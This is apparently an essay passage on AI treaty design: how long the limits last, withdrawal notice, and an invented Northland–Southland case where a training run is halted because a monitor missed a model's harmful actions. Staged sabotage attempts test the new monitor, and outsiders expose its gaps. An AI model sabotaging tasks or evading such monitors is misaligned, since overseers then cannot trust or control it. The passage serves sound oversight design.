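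The clause must also settle what happens if nobody acts. Under MIRI's Article IV, a halted run stays halted until the ISIA approves it. Finke instead recommends that a wider agreement to limit AI end by default after five years. A new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, and if the parties could not accept them in time, they could agree to extend the agreement by two years or end it.

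A fixed end makes such an agreement easier to join, because no state gives up its options permanently. But a government that wants the limits gone can refuse every proposed condition and wait for the end date. Finke argues that fixed periods also let developers who expect no renewal spend the last months preparing to scale up as soon as the limit ends. If a halted run has already caused alarm, the halt should continue by default.

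States may still want to be able to withdraw if a country outside the agreement catches up. Finke suggests requiring four months' notice, based on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far. The reasoning is sensible, but the figure will soon be out of date if companies learn to build faster.

### An invented example

Northland and Southland are invented countries. On 1 March 2027 a laboratory in Northland halts a 100-day training run with 40 days to go, because its monitoring software missed several of the model's harmful actions in a test. Northland notifies Southland two days later. Northland's regulator requires a new monitor to catch at least 95 of 100 staged sabotage attempts to pass.

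The monitor catches 98 of the 100 attempts, and on 1 June the regulator clears the run. Southland's experts read the evidence in a secure room and report on 1 July that they "cannot confirm" the restart is safe. They explain that the laboratory's own staff wrote all the attempts, so the monitor may recognise only the tricks its makers thought of. They add that nobody knows how well it will work on the finished model.

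**With a right of review but no delay**, the laboratory resumes training on 1 June and finishes on 11 July. Northland takes the first objection seriously and has outsiders write 100 new attempts. On 15 July it learns that the monitor caught only 81 of them. Southland was right, but the weights have existed for four days. The regulator can forbid the laboratory to use or release the model and order it to guard the weights strictly, but cannot be sure that nobody has copied them.

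**With a 60-day delay**, the laboratory may not resume before 31 July unless it closes the gap earlier. The same test gives the same score on 15 July, while the model is still unfinished, so the regulator withdraws its approval. Southland has changed the outcome by finding a missing test in time, without vetoing anything.

If the monitor had caught 97 of the new attempts, the objection about the laboratory's staff would have been resolved. Southland's experts might still write, correctly, that they cannot confirm that the finished model is safe, because it cannot be tested yet. Northland should not wait for evidence that only more training can produce. It could end the 44-day delay on 15 July and approve only 20 of the remaining 40 days of training. The approval would lapse on 4 August, and the monitor would have to pass again on the stronger model before the laboratory could continue.
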